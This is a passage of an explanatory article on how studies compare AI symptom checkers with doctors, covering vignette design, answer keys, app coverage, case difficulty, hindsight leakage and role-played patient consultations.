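# Comparing AI symptom checkers with doctors: simulated consultations, history-taking and blinded judging

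## Symptom checkers and the first comparisons with doctors

A symptom checker is software that asks a person about their symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Most are websites or phone apps for people without medical training, but the term now also covers general chatbots used in the same way. In the first direct comparison, published in 2016, doctors did much better than the software. Several later studies, many of them by companies that build symptom checkers, report that the software did as well as doctors or better. Both the software and the study designs have changed a great deal since 2016, so interpreting a result requires looking at both.

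### What goes in and what comes out

A session usually begins with a few personal details and a main complaint, followed by a series of questions. One of the eight checkers in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of heart attack cases, asked for sex, age, medical history and the main complaint. It then posed about 43 questions per case, each with the options yes, no and "I don't know", and returned up to five diagnoses with advice on where to seek care. Checkers often attach a likelihood to each condition. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* reports that the typical wording is that seven out of ten people with these symptoms turned out to have this condition.

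*Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) separates "diagnostic" symptom checkers, which list conditions, from "triage" checkers, which only tell the user whether to go to a hospital, see a family doctor, visit a pharmacy or rest in bed.

There are two main ways to build a symptom checker. The older way is a network that people assemble by hand. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, describe the network behind the app of Babylon Health, the London company that employed most of them. Risk factors form the top layer, diseases the middle and symptoms the bottom. Each disease has a prior probability based on epidemiological data for the user's region. Medical experts estimated the probability for each link from a disease to a symptom, such as the chance that someone with kidney stones vomits.

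A symptom with ten possible causes would in principle need a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Babylon's network needs only ten probabilities, one per cause, because it uses a simplification called noisy-OR, which treats each disease as producing the symptom independently of the others. If disease A causes a cough with probability 0.6 and disease B with probability 0.5, a person with both has no cough only if neither disease causes one. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of a cough is 0.8. As the user answers questions, the program recalculates the probability of every disease and looks for the follow-up question that would best help confirm or rule out the candidates.

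For urgency, the same program weighs probability against harm. It has six levels of advice, from self-care up to calling an ambulance, and for each level *a* it computes

total cost of *a* = Σ [ P(disease *d*, given the answers) × harm(*d*, *a*) ] + penalty(*a*)

where the sum runs over all diseases *d*. It recommends the level with the lowest total. The harm term pushes towards caution, since a 2% chance of a brain haemorrhage can outweigh a 90% chance of a tension headache. The penalty grows with urgency and pushes back, or the program would send everybody to hospital. Fixed rules override the sum when certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms turn up. (Not every hand-built checker computes probabilities. Babylon's earlier product, the one Middleton and colleagues describe, led users through a graph of multiple-choice questions and added up points of "clinical worry".)

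The newer kind of symptom checker is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It reads what the user writes in ordinary sentences and composes the next question or answer directly, without a hand-made table of diseases. Developers steer it largely through written instructions, which can affect its accuracy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an agent running on Google's Gemini. One version was told only to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four had to draw out more information, through set questions or a minimum number of turns, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. Such systems have also been used in clinics. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues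 (2026) had one take histories from real urgent-care patients.

Language models complicate testing because they can give a different answer when the same case is run again. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran Doctorina, a commercial symptom checker, twice on the same 150 simulated patients. For 22 of them, the diagnosis it named first was right on one run but not the other.

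### Vignettes, triage and the OSCE

A vignette is a written description of an invented or adapted patient, used as a test case. An appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* contains the 45 vignettes that a Harvard group used in both of the early studies below. In one of the shortest, a 45-year-old man comes to the emergency department an hour after a sudden pain began in his left flank. The pain runs down towards the groin, no position relieves it, and he is nauseated and vomiting. The reference diagnosis, which the study counts as the right answer, is kidney stones.

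When the group later gave this case to an early version of ChatGPT, its reply included an abdominal aortic aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery), kidney stones, diverticulitis, appendicitis and a stomach ulcer. A list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood, is called a differential diagnosis.

Triage is the decision about how urgently, and where, a patient should seek care. The Harvard group classified the kidney-stone case as an emergency, so telling the man to rest at home would be under-triage. Sending someone with a common cold to the emergency department would be over-triage.

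A vignette lists the facts of a case, whereas in a consultation someone has to ask for them, which is called history-taking. Medical schools test this skill with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which candidates see trained simulated patients and examiners mark their performance against fixed criteria. In an OSCE version of the kidney-stone case, the simulated patient might say only "my side is killing me", and mention the vomiting if the candidate asked about it.

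### The audit of 2015

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free English-language symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. Fifteen cases needed emergency care (such as a blood clot in the lung), fifteen needed non-emergency medical care (such as a middle-ear infection) and fifteen needed only self-care (such as a viral cold). In *BMJ: Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, Comstock counted eleven checkers that gave both diagnoses and triage advice, eight that gave only diagnoses and four that gave only triage advice.

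The checkers put the reference diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%) and somewhere in their top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations overall, but accuracy fell from 80% for emergencies to 55% for ordinary cases and 33% for cases suited to self-care. The checkers erred towards caution, advising people to see doctors when they did not need to.

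These percentages have two limitations. First, not every checker handled every case, so the averages mix checkers that faced somewhat different sets of cases. Nineteen diagnosing checkers and 45 vignettes should yield 855 evaluations, but the study has 770; for triage it has 532 out of a possible 675. Second, because the cases are split evenly among three triage categories, a checker that always recommends the emergency department scores exactly one third, and at least one of the 23 did always recommend it. Triage scores in the study ranged from 33% to 78%, so the lowest score is what a program could get without using the symptoms at all.

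### Doctors on the same cases

In October 2016 the Harvard group published a follow-up research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* comparing physicians' answers to the same 45 vignettes with the checkers' results. The physicians were users of Human Dx, an online platform where doctors work through written cases, and they did not know which cases belonged to the study, according to AJMC's *Physicians Outperform Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Accuracy* (2016). Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reports that 234 physicians took part and at least 20 solved each vignette. They typed their diagnoses as free text, in order of likelihood.

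The table gives the share of answers that contained the reference diagnosis. The first two rows and the figures for high-acuity and uncommon conditions come from AJMC, except the checkers' overall 34%, which comes from Semigran and colleagues. The remaining figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps*.

| | Physicians | Symptom checkers |
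|---|---|---|
| Listed first, all cases | 72.1% | 34% |
| In the top three, all cases | 84.3% | 51.2% |
| Listed first, high-acuity cases | 79.1% | 24.3% |
| Listed first, low-acuity cases | 65% | 41% |
| Listed first, common conditions | 70% | 38% |
| Listed first, uncommon conditions | 75.5% | 28.1% |

*Doctors Beat Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Contest* (Doyle, 2016) reports that physicians outperformed the checkers on every vignette. Seniority did not explain their lead, since about half of them were still in training and interns did about as well as attending physicians. The gap was widest in urgent cases, where it matters most. Yet the checkers had sent 80% of emergencies to emergency care while naming the right condition first in only 24% of them. A program can flag a case as dangerous without identifying the condition, which is one reason to score diagnosis and triage separately,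 though the 2016 letter compared only diagnosis.

These results come from consumer websites of the mid-2010s, years before people could describe their symptoms to a chatbot like ChatGPT, so they don't show what current software can do. But later researchers either copied the study design or tried to fix its flaws.

### Why the contest was uneven

For the man with flank pain, the physician read a few sentences and typed "kidney stones." A medical writer had chosen every detail in those sentences and included nothing irrelevant.

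The checker did not receive the vignette's text, so someone had to choose a main complaint and then answer the program's questions. It might ask whether the patient had a fever, blood in his urine or a previous episode, none of which the vignette mentions. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, report that one researcher entered all the cases in the 2015 audit, and that most later studies followed the same procedure. They also report that when the vignette doesn't contain an answer, clinicians use their own judgement, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come from the program, the person entering the case, or missing information in the vignette, and the score does not show which.

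*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence of how much the gaps in the case texts affected triage. It repeated the audit in 2020 with the same 45 cases, but first had two physicians add details that a good checker would need, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. Among the eight apps that appeared in both tests, it rose from 55.9% to 58.3%. Triage accuracy stayed low even with fuller case texts, so bad data entry does not explain the checkers' whole deficit. The repeat also scored diagnosis, in 520 evaluations across 14 apps, but it compared the apps with laypeople judging urgency, so it could not remeasure the 38-point gap between checkers and physicians.

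The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions, which is a large part of what doctors are good at. Breda and colleagues cite older studies in which the history alone supplied the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. A finished case summary removes the risk that a doctor will fail to ask something, but also the chance to ask a better question. The checkers did ask questions, but the person typing in the answers often had none to give. The 2016 figures show that physicians did far better with a finished summary than those checkers did with a typist, but not which would have done better with a patient, because neither was tested on questioning one.

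Babylon's researchers made this objection in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018). In the published version, Baker and colleagues repeat it, saying the 2016 conclusions do not rest on a "fair or realistic comparison". The objection was right, although the researchers had a product to defend. They responded with a role-play study in which doctors and software both had to question a simulated patient.

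The SymptomAI study has the same fault. The AI conducted the interviews, and the clinicians it was compared with only read the transcripts. This time the doctors were limited to the questions the AI chose, and the AI did better. Nkansah and colleagues had both Doctorina and the physicians ask their own questions. Doctorina named the right condition first in 82.0% of cases and the physicians in 57.0%. That 57% can't be compared with the 72% from 2016, because the cases, the language and the doctors were all different. The study also comes from Doctorina's own developer, but it at least tests both sides on the same task.

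### The stages of a fair comparison

A study that avoids these problems has to get seven things right, in roughly this order.

1. The cases should resemble the complaints that people actually bring to a symptom checker, and independent clinicians should settle the right diagnosis and the acceptable range of urgency before the contest starts.
2. The simulated patient needs a script full enough to cover the questions that either side is likely to ask, and must give both sides the same facts.
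3. The questioning should start from the same opening complaint for doctor and machine, with everything else available only to the side that asks for it.
4. The doctors' working conditions, including the medium and the time allowed, should be close enough to normal practice that the study measures their skill and not their discomfort.
5. The judges should rate answers without knowing which came from a doctor, which means that both sides' answers must look alike on the page.
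6. The scoring should treat diagnosis and urgency separately, and should give no free credit for very long lists or for sending everyone to hospital.
7. The statistics should compare doctor and machine case by case, and should reflect how few doctors and how few cases most of these studies contain.

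## Choosing the cases and fixing the right answers

Most patients in these comparisons are fictional, so researchers have to write the cases and decide the right answers. Their choices can shift a score by ten or twenty percentage points, which in some studies is more than the gap between the doctors and the software.

### Writing the cases

A case writer usually starts from a disease, such as kidney stones, and works out what a patient would complain of and how they would answer follow-up questions. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, 2024) describes this process for an unusually large set of 400 vignettes. Three doctors on the research team compiled the cases from medical websites and exam material, including some for the US medical licensing exam. Each vignette lists up to three main complaints, the patient's history, the findings that are absent, and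 the correct diagnosis with its alternatives. Seven outside doctors then read every case on a web portal, without seeing one another's reviews, and accepted or rejected it. The team revised rejected cases and resubmitted them until at least five of the seven accepted.

A review like this removes confusing or implausible cases. It is a weaker check on the answers, because the vignette includes the diagnosis. Reviewers can more easily agree that kidney stones would explain a patient's story than diagnose kidney stones from the story alone.

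Real patients can also supply the material for vignettes. Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, tested eight apps and seven general practitioners (GPs, the British term for family doctors) on 200 vignettes. They based 64 of these on transcripts of calls to NHS Direct, a telephone advice line that British nurses ran until 2014, and made up the other 136. The GPs did much better on the made-up cases, on average naming the reference diagnosis first 15.0 percentage points more often and including it in their top three 11.7 points more often. This is what one would expect if real callers' accounts are messier than invented ones, but the two groups of cases also differed in other ways. For example, heart and circulation problems made up 11% of the NHS cases and 5% of the rest.

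Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, instead of having someone write them. They collected two weeks of posts, 8,794 in all, and drew from them at random, discarding unsuitable ones, until they had 45 that matched the mix of symptoms people typically enter into symptom checkers. They changed only typos and units. Laypeople, apps and language models all judged urgency better on these posts than on the 45 Harvard vignettes of 2015, with odds of a correct answer about 1.5 to 2 times as high. The ranking of the best apps also changed. Some of the apps' gain may reflect newer software, because their results on the Harvard cases were several years older, but that can't explain why laypeople also did better on the posts.

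Real material made the task harder in one study and easier in the other, so artificial cases don't err in a predictable direction and no fixed adjustment can correct for them. Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that forum posts don't contain answers to the further questions a checker or a doctor might ask. The posts work for judging urgency from a fixed text, but in a role-played consultation someone has to invent the patient's missing details.

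### Who decides what is right

Gilbert and colleagues used two panels. In the first, three experienced GPs edited the vignettes and decided the reference diagnosis and its alternatives by majority. A separate panel of three set the urgency, on six levels from home care to calling an ambulance, so the people judging urgency had no stake in someone else's diagnosis.

Neither arrangement shows whether doctors who see only the story would reach the official answer. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking*. The Royal College of General Practitioners supplied 139 vignettes, each with three diagnoses in order of likelihood and one of three urgency levels: self-care, primary care or urgent care. Three independent GPs then received the stories without the answers. They put the College's leading diagnosis first in only 72,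 81 and 74 cases, although they included it among their three diagnoses about four times in five. They also disagreed about urgency, choosing urgent care for 45, 38 and 83 cases, compared with the College's 32.

The researchers merged the two sets of answers into a new key and used both keys to score a symptom checker called Healthily. Six people each entered all the cases, producing 834 simulated consultations, and the published scores cover 556 of them. Healthily's advice on urgency matched the College's key in 43.3% of runs and the merged key in 61.9%. With the merged key, matches for the leading diagnosis anywhere in the top three rose from 37.4% to 41.2%, but exact matches in first place fell from 26.1% to 24.3%.

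The jump in the urgency score looks like a striking demonstration that the key matters, but the numbers behind it are odd. The results list 127 runs without usable urgency advice under the old key and only 14 under the new one, though changing the key cannot change what the checker recommended. Leaving those runs out, the match rises from 56.2% to 63.5%, which is a good deal less dramatic. The rule had changed too. The College chose the urgency that suited the most likely diagnosis, while the merged key used the most severe one. If a patient probably has indigestion but might be having a heart attack, the College's rule can point to self-care and the new rule points to the emergency department. Both are defensible, and a cautious program will tend to do better under the second. (Healthily funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.)

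Schmieding and colleagues give a more basic reason for disagreement. When a patient first describes a new complaint, the scan or blood test that would settle the diagnosis hasn't happened yet, so several diagnoses and levels of urgency may be reasonable.

One way to allow for this is to accept a range of answers. For Babylon's role-play study, Baker and colleagues had a senior doctor set the lowest and highest acceptable urgency for each vignette, and counted any advice within that range as appropriate. By that doctor's ranges, Babylon's software gave appropriate advice in 90.0% of cases and the human doctors in 90.5%. Three GPs employed by Babylon then set their own ranges for the same cases, and whether the software or the doctors did better depended on whose ranges were used. With one GP's ranges the doctors scored 83.5% and the software 74.0%, while with another's the software scored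 75.0% and the doctors 71.5%.

### Cases the software cannot take

Doctors in these studies have to answer every case, but software often can't. Its coverage is the share of cases for which it gives any answer. An app may exclude children or pregnant women, lack a whole specialty such as mental health, fail to recognise the main complaint, or finish its questions without giving a result.

Researchers can hide gaps in the software's coverage by writing cases only about conditions it knows, or by dropping cases it cannot handle. Babylon's researchers did both. Every condition in the 100 role-play vignettes came from the list that the software modelled. For a further test on the Harvard vignettes, Baker and colleagues left out children's illnesses, skin conditions and tetanus, cutting the set from 45 cases to 30. The software put the reference diagnosis first in 21 of the 30 (70.0%), compared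 with an average of 75.3% for three doctors. If the 15 missing cases counted as failures, its score would be 21 out of 45, or 47%.

Enrico Coiera, a health informatics researcher, objected to this choice of cases within days of the study's first release. In a blog post, *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018), he wrote that the vignettes tested Babylon "on what it knows", and that it would probably have scored much worse on independent cases about other diseases. The study also used practice cases for the British GP exam, again leaving out those outside the software's range. Coiera pointed out that the doctors were not also allowed to skip the cases they were bad at. He proposed drawing cases at random and giving the same ones to the software and the doctors.

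Coiera also likened the study to testing a machine-learning system on the data used to build it. That overstates the problem a little, because outside doctors wrote the role-play vignettes and Babylon tuned its settings on different cases. But the objection about case selection still holds, because Babylon's results describe how the software performs when the patient is already known to have a disease it covers, and a patient at home can't confirm that. Restricting the cases may also have helped the doctors somewhat, because they had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list and so knew that the answer was on it.

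Gilbert and colleagues measured coverage directly. Eight GPs who had never worked for Ada Health, the maker of one of the apps, typed in the vignettes, and each vignette was entered into each app once. The seven GPs being tested instead held telephone consultations with the lead case writer, who played the patient. Five completed all 200, and the other two stopped at 130 and 100.

The main diagnosis scores count every case, so an app was marked wrong when it gave no answer. The researchers called this the "required-answer" approach, and also reported "provided-answer" scores that leave out cases without an answer. In the table, the "all cases" column shows the required-answer scores. The "answered cases" column shows the provided-answer scores, calculated by dividing the top-three score by the coverage.

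| | Cases with any diagnosis | Reference diagnosis in top three, all cases | Reference diagnosis in top three, answered cases | Safe urgency advice, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs (average) | – | 82.1% | – | 97.0% |
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 97.0% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62.1% | 95.1% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 80.0% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48.3% | 81.3% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 44.7% | 87.3% |
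| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 44.7% | 97.8% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38.2% | not scored |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36.4% | 92.6% |

Babylon ranked sixth of the eight apps when every case counted, but second when only the cases it answered did. Adults who aren't pregnant may care more about the ranking on answered cases, since they aren't affected when an app excludes children and pregnant women. A health service choosing an app for everybody needs the ranking on all cases, and so does anyone comparing apps with doctors.

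The urgency column covers only the cases in which an app gave advice, which is the more lenient approach. Advice counts as "safe" if it is at most one level less urgent than the reference level. Symptomate's 97.8% is slightly higher than the GPs' 97.0%, but Symptomate gave no advice for a large share of the patients.

All seven GPs beat every app at naming the right condition first. When the right condition only had to be among the top three suggestions, Ada's score did not differ significantly from those of several GPs, and no other app scored close to Ada. But Ada Health paid for the study, and all but one of its 17 authors had worked for the company, advised it or held shares in it. Two of the three case writers were Ada employees, and four of the seven GPs had once worked for its telehealth service. As a precaution, the researchers chose case writers who had no role in developing the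 app's medical reasoning and had outside panels set the right answers. They concede that the wording of the cases may still have suited apps better than real patients' descriptions would.

The study by Hammoud, whose corresponding author works for the checker company Avey, tested six checkers on 400 vignettes that Avey's team had compiled. Avey ranked highest, naming the reference diagnosis first in 67.5% of cases, compared with an average of 61.2% for three doctors who read the full vignettes. The individual doctors ranged from 49.7% to 72.5%, so a different three could have reversed the result. In both studies, the winning app belonged to the company that wrote the cases. The cases weren't necessarily rigged, since a company with a weak app has little reason to publish a comparison. Ada came second in Avey's study, on a competitor's cases, which suggests that its earlier lead over the other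 apps didn't come only from being tested on its own vignettes.

Babylon did far worse on Avey's cases than on Ada's. It listed diagnoses for only 34 of Avey's 400 cases and named the right condition first in about 2% of the 400. Its coverage, the share of cases for which it listed any diagnoses, was less than a tenth, down from about half on Ada's cases two years earlier. A coverage figure therefore holds only for a particular version of an app and a particular set of patients.

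### Common diseases, rare diseases and people who are fine

Case sets usually contain far more rare disease than a family doctor sees. In Avey's set, 44.5% of the vignettes concern less common conditions. Including more of these cases makes sense because a random sample of patients might contain hundreds of colds before the first blood clot in the lung, but it means the average score no longer estimates how often the software or the doctor would be right in practice.

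A set can also contain too few patients without the disease in question. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* covers three checkers, one each for endometriosis, fibroids and polycystic ovary syndrome. When one of them flagged a case, it was right 80% to 84.6% of the time. That figure depends heavily on what share of the cases have the condition. Suppose a checker catches 90% of women who have a disease and correctly clears 80% of those who don't. If 500 out of 1,000 women have the disease, the checker flags 450 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 82% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 have it, the same checker flags 90 correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 33% of its flags are right.

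An obvious repair is to weight each case by how common its disease is:

weighted score = (sum of the weights of the cases answered correctly) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A doctor who sees ten cases and misses one scores 90% if every case counts equally. If the missed disease is very common and carries 91 of 100 units of weight, while the other nine carry one unit each, the same doctor scores 9%. A colleague who recognises only the common disease scores 91%.

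Neither number is a sensible summary of a doctor's performance, because the weights make the ten-case exam almost a one-case exam. Its effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 100² ÷ (91² + 9 × 1²), or about 1.2 cases.

When Baker and colleagues reweighted Babylon's results by the yearly incidence of each disease, the software's accuracy and the ratings of its lists improved relative to the doctors', and some doctors' scores dropped considerably. The researchers traced much of this to a few vignettes. Doctor A, for example, had left out the reference diagnosis in nine of 47 cases, including one very common disease. They warned that the reweighted results were highly sensitive to individual cases. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the software would beat doctors in ordinary practice.

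Weighting cases by incidence also means that rare emergencies barely affect the overall score, though missing one could kill someone. A sounder approach is to include many different cases of the common complaints from the start and to report results for rare, dangerous cases separately.

### Cases that measure nothing

A realistic case can still be useless for telling good performers from bad ones. Exam designers check for this with two statistics. Item difficulty, despite its name, is the share of participants who get a case right. It ranges from 0, when nobody solves the case, to 1, when everyone does, and cases at either extreme don't help to rank participants. Item-total correlation measures whether the participants who solve a given case also do well overall. If the three strongest of five checkers solve a case and the two weakest miss it, the correlation is positive. If only the two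 weakest solve it, the correlation is negative, probably because the case text is misleading or the answer key is wrong.

Many of the cases in two well-known symptom-checker audits had very low or even negative correlations. Checkers in these audits also tended to answer the easier cases and skip the harder ones, so their published triage scores were often too high. Most of the checkers changed rank after a correction for the difficulty of the cases each had answered. Kopka and Feufel call this corrected figure the Capability Comparison Score and recommend reporting it whenever a study tests several checkers. They also advise testing the cases on some checkers first, removing any cases with a zero or negative correlation, and keeping at least 45. They chose this minimum for practical reasons, since they know of no evidence on the best number.

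The trial run needs care when the comparison includes doctors. A case that every checker misses and every doctor solves has a difficulty of zero among checkers and can't distinguish one checker from another, but it shows the difference between checkers and doctors as clearly as any case can. Kopka and Feufel allow such cases to be kept if they are clinically plausible and physicians can solve them, because excluding them would inflate the software's scores.

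### Cases that give the answer away

Once a case set is public, a language model may have been trained on both the cases and their answers. The Harvard vignettes have been online since July 2015, and researchers still use them to test AI, as in *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*. A model that had memorized the answers would appear to diagnose well, and outsiders can seldom check its training data. Gilbert and colleagues kept their vignettes private because app makers could have tuned their products to them.

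Keeping cases secret also prevents other researchers from checking them for the faults described above. A systematic review, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, found that only two of the included studies had published their vignettes, and called for open access. Hammoud published all 400 of his, with screenshots of the apps' answers. A reasonable compromise is to write new cases for each study, keep them private until testing is over and then release them, accepting that nobody should test a language model on them again.

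The text of a case can also point to the diagnosis because the person who wrote it already knew the diagnosis. Many AI tests use cases based on discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Zhu, Li and Mao measured this effect in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), using records from 27,489 emergency admissions at a US medical centre. For 1,053 of the patients, they prepared several versions of each case and asked four language models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

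The models were right 25.4% of the time when they read what the hospital had recorded at arrival: the main complaint, vital signs and other triage notes, along with the patient's earlier medical history. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when they read a typical test-case summary, which one of the four models had written from the later records, and to 45.3% when they read the history section of the discharge summary. In a repeat on 1,091 other patients, the two later texts again raised accuracy, by 11.1 and 18.1 points.

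Test designers usually try to keep a case summary from giving away the diagnosis by removing the name of the disease. Here that lowered all the scores by a few points and left the gaps between them unchanged, because most of the giveaways were other details in the summary. "Melena", the medical term for black, tarry stools, points to bleeding in the gut almost as plainly as the diagnosis would. A patient might well have mentioned black stools on arrival, or a doctor who knew about the bleeding might have picked out that detail afterwards, and it's unclear from the summary which happened.

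The database has no notes of what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, so the arrival version lacks details that good questioning would have brought out. The gaps are therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. When Zhu and colleagues gave the cases to six AI agents that could order examinations before deciding, the later texts again raised every agent's score but barely changed their ranking. Hindsight may therefore have little effect on how similar programs rank. No doctors took part, so it is still unknown whether a tidy summary written with hindsight helps software more than it helps doctors.

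## Role-played consultations: scripts, patients and data entry

In a role-played consultation, a person relays a written case to the doctor or software that has to diagnose it. They choose the words for each symptom, decide how much to say, and have to answer questions the case writer never thought of. These choices and answers can make the case easier or harder to diagnose, and not always equally for the doctor and the software.

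### Babylon's protocol of June 2018

Baker and colleagues ran the role-play study in the format of an OSCE, with four rounds on consecutive days. It went like this:

1. Outside doctors wrote 100 vignettes about patients aged 16 or over.
2. In each round, up to four GPs played patients and up to four others acted as the doctors. Babylon hired the doctors, seven in all, as locums (temporary staff). Some of the GPs playing patients were Babylon employees, but nobody in either group had helped develop the software.
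3. Each "patient" received one vignette and had a separate consultation about it with every doctor in the round and with the chatbot.
4. After each consultation, the researchers recorded a differential diagnosis and a triage decision. The doctors picked their diagnoses from the software's own list of conditions, so that the wording would not tell the judges who had produced them.
5. Once a patient had seen all the doctors and used the chatbot, they received a new vignette and started again.

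The seven doctors' case counts add up to 396 consultations, or about four per vignette, and the software had one consultation for each of the 100 vignettes. If each round took a day and had its full four patients, each GP playing a patient would have done about 31 consultations a day.

### What the patient may reveal

Babylon's vignettes group the facts of a case by what an interviewer must do to get them. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* includes a full example about a 35-year-old man with allergic rhinitis (hay fever).

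| When | What the patient says |
|---|---|
| At the start | "I've been sneezing and have a stuffy nose." |
| If the interviewer asks an open question | It happens every spring. His eyes itch and his nose runs. Going outdoors can make it worse. |
| Only if the interviewer asks directly | He has an occasional cough, an itchy throat and red eyes, and feels generally unwell. He has no fever, chills or trouble breathing. Benadryl, an allergy medicine, helps but makes him sleepy. |

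Suppose one doctor begins with "Tell me more about that." The man says it happens every spring, his eyes itch and it's worse outdoors. After a quick check for fever and breathing trouble, the doctor diagnoses hay fever. Another doctor goes straight to a checklist and asks about fever, cough, sore throat and general health. The man truthfully reports an occasional cough, an itchy throat, no fever and feeling unwell. He never mentions that it happens every spring, and this doctor diagnoses a common cold.

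The case writer can therefore make a case harder by moving a fact from the open layer to the direct one. The layers can also favour either the doctor or the software. Many checkers ask only specific questions with fixed answers and can't ask open ones. When Babylon's team tested its software on 36 practice cases for the British GP exam, they gave it the main complaint and then only the facts it asked about directly. Under that rule, a checker needs separate questions about the season, the eyes and the outdoors, while a doctor gets all three facts by saying "tell me more". The direct layer rewards thoroughness, which suits software because it doesn't tire or forget questions. A chatbot built on a language model can ask both kinds of question, so the layers disadvantage it much less.

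In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) deliberately designed cases in which the patient revealed certain facts only if asked directly, and the interviewer needed those facts to recognise a dangerous condition. In a back-pain case, for example, the interviewer had to ask about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, which can point to an infection of the spine. The researchers also acted out every case beforehand to remove unintended hints and make sure that reasonable questioning would uncover the essential facts.

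### Who plays the patient

Babylon chose GPs because they would interpret the vignettes accurately, and accepted that they would be less realistic as laypeople. A GP can also improvise a medically plausible answer when the script has none. But some of these GPs worked for Babylon, whose product was being tested. In *Paper Review*, Coiera pointed out that they might know how best to present information to the software and so help it unintentionally. He would have preferred independent actors or, ideally, real patients. Nobody has measured how much the employees helped, if at all, but the risk is easy to avoid. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* describes a study that used separate groups of outside GPs, none of them familiar with the checkers, to write the cases, enter them and classify them.

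Babylon had tried professional actors two years earlier. Middleton and colleagues compared its triage app with 12 doctors and 17 nurses on 102 vignettes written by a Babylon medical expert. The actors consulted the doctors and nurses and also used the app, with instructions to answer only from the vignette and to give each fact only when asked for it. The app's advice had the right level of urgency in 88.2% of cases and the nurses' in 73.5%. For the doctors, the paper gives 75.5% in one place and 77.5% in another. Their consultations lasted 3 minutes 12 seconds on average.

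The doctors failed to send two emergencies to hospital, and the nurses failed to send three. Middleton and colleagues had not expected this and suggested that the actors might have departed from the vignettes, a possibility they were still investigating when they published. If actors left out symptoms in those consultations, they may have done so in others, which puts the whole comparison in doubt.

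Even people experienced in playing patients in medical exams depart from their scripts. In *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014), physicians checked video recordings from an Alberta OSCE for doctors trained abroad. Six people played the same woman with an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), and the physicians checked six consultations for each. One of the six volunteered information about the main complaint every time, making the exam easier for those candidates, while the other five never did. In 20 of the 36 consultations, the patient gave details of her gynaecological history before the candidate had asked.

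Earlier research cited by Baig and colleagues was more reassuring about history-taking, with 93.5% of the details accurate. It also found that accuracy fell after the seventh to tenth session of the day, which would be a concern for Babylon's GPs, with their roughly 31 sessions. Baig and colleagues saw no effect of time in their own study.

Exam organisers try to prevent such differences with strict rules. In *Why didn't they see my scars?*, people who play patients in OSCEs describe scripts that forbid improvisation and limit what they may reveal. These rules help ensure candidates are treated equally, but they remove much of what makes real patients difficult, such as rambling, forgetting things and changing their story.

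Google's studies used people with medical training to play the patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients by text chat. The 20 patient actors were medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and nurse practitioners, all with OSCE experience. Shah and colleagues tested AI co-clinician, a later system that works by live video, with ten residents as the patients. They wanted doctors because the patients had to show physical signs. For example, someone playing a patient with gallbladder disease has to press under the ribs on the right side, breathe in, and catch their breath at the right moment.

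Shah and colleagues concede that residents follow such instructions very precisely and probably use clinical vocabulary, and they recommend using professional actors in future studies. If doctors are better than software at making sense of vague or muddled accounts, a test with patients who speak like doctors will not show it.

### Patients run by a language model

Human simulated patients are expensive to recruit and train, and medical educators increasingly use language models instead. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, measured how closely ten models match human performers. Using transcripts of 21 interviews about respiratory complaints, they gave each model the patient's details, asked it the clinician's original questions one by one, and compared its answers with the human performer's over 1,095 turns.

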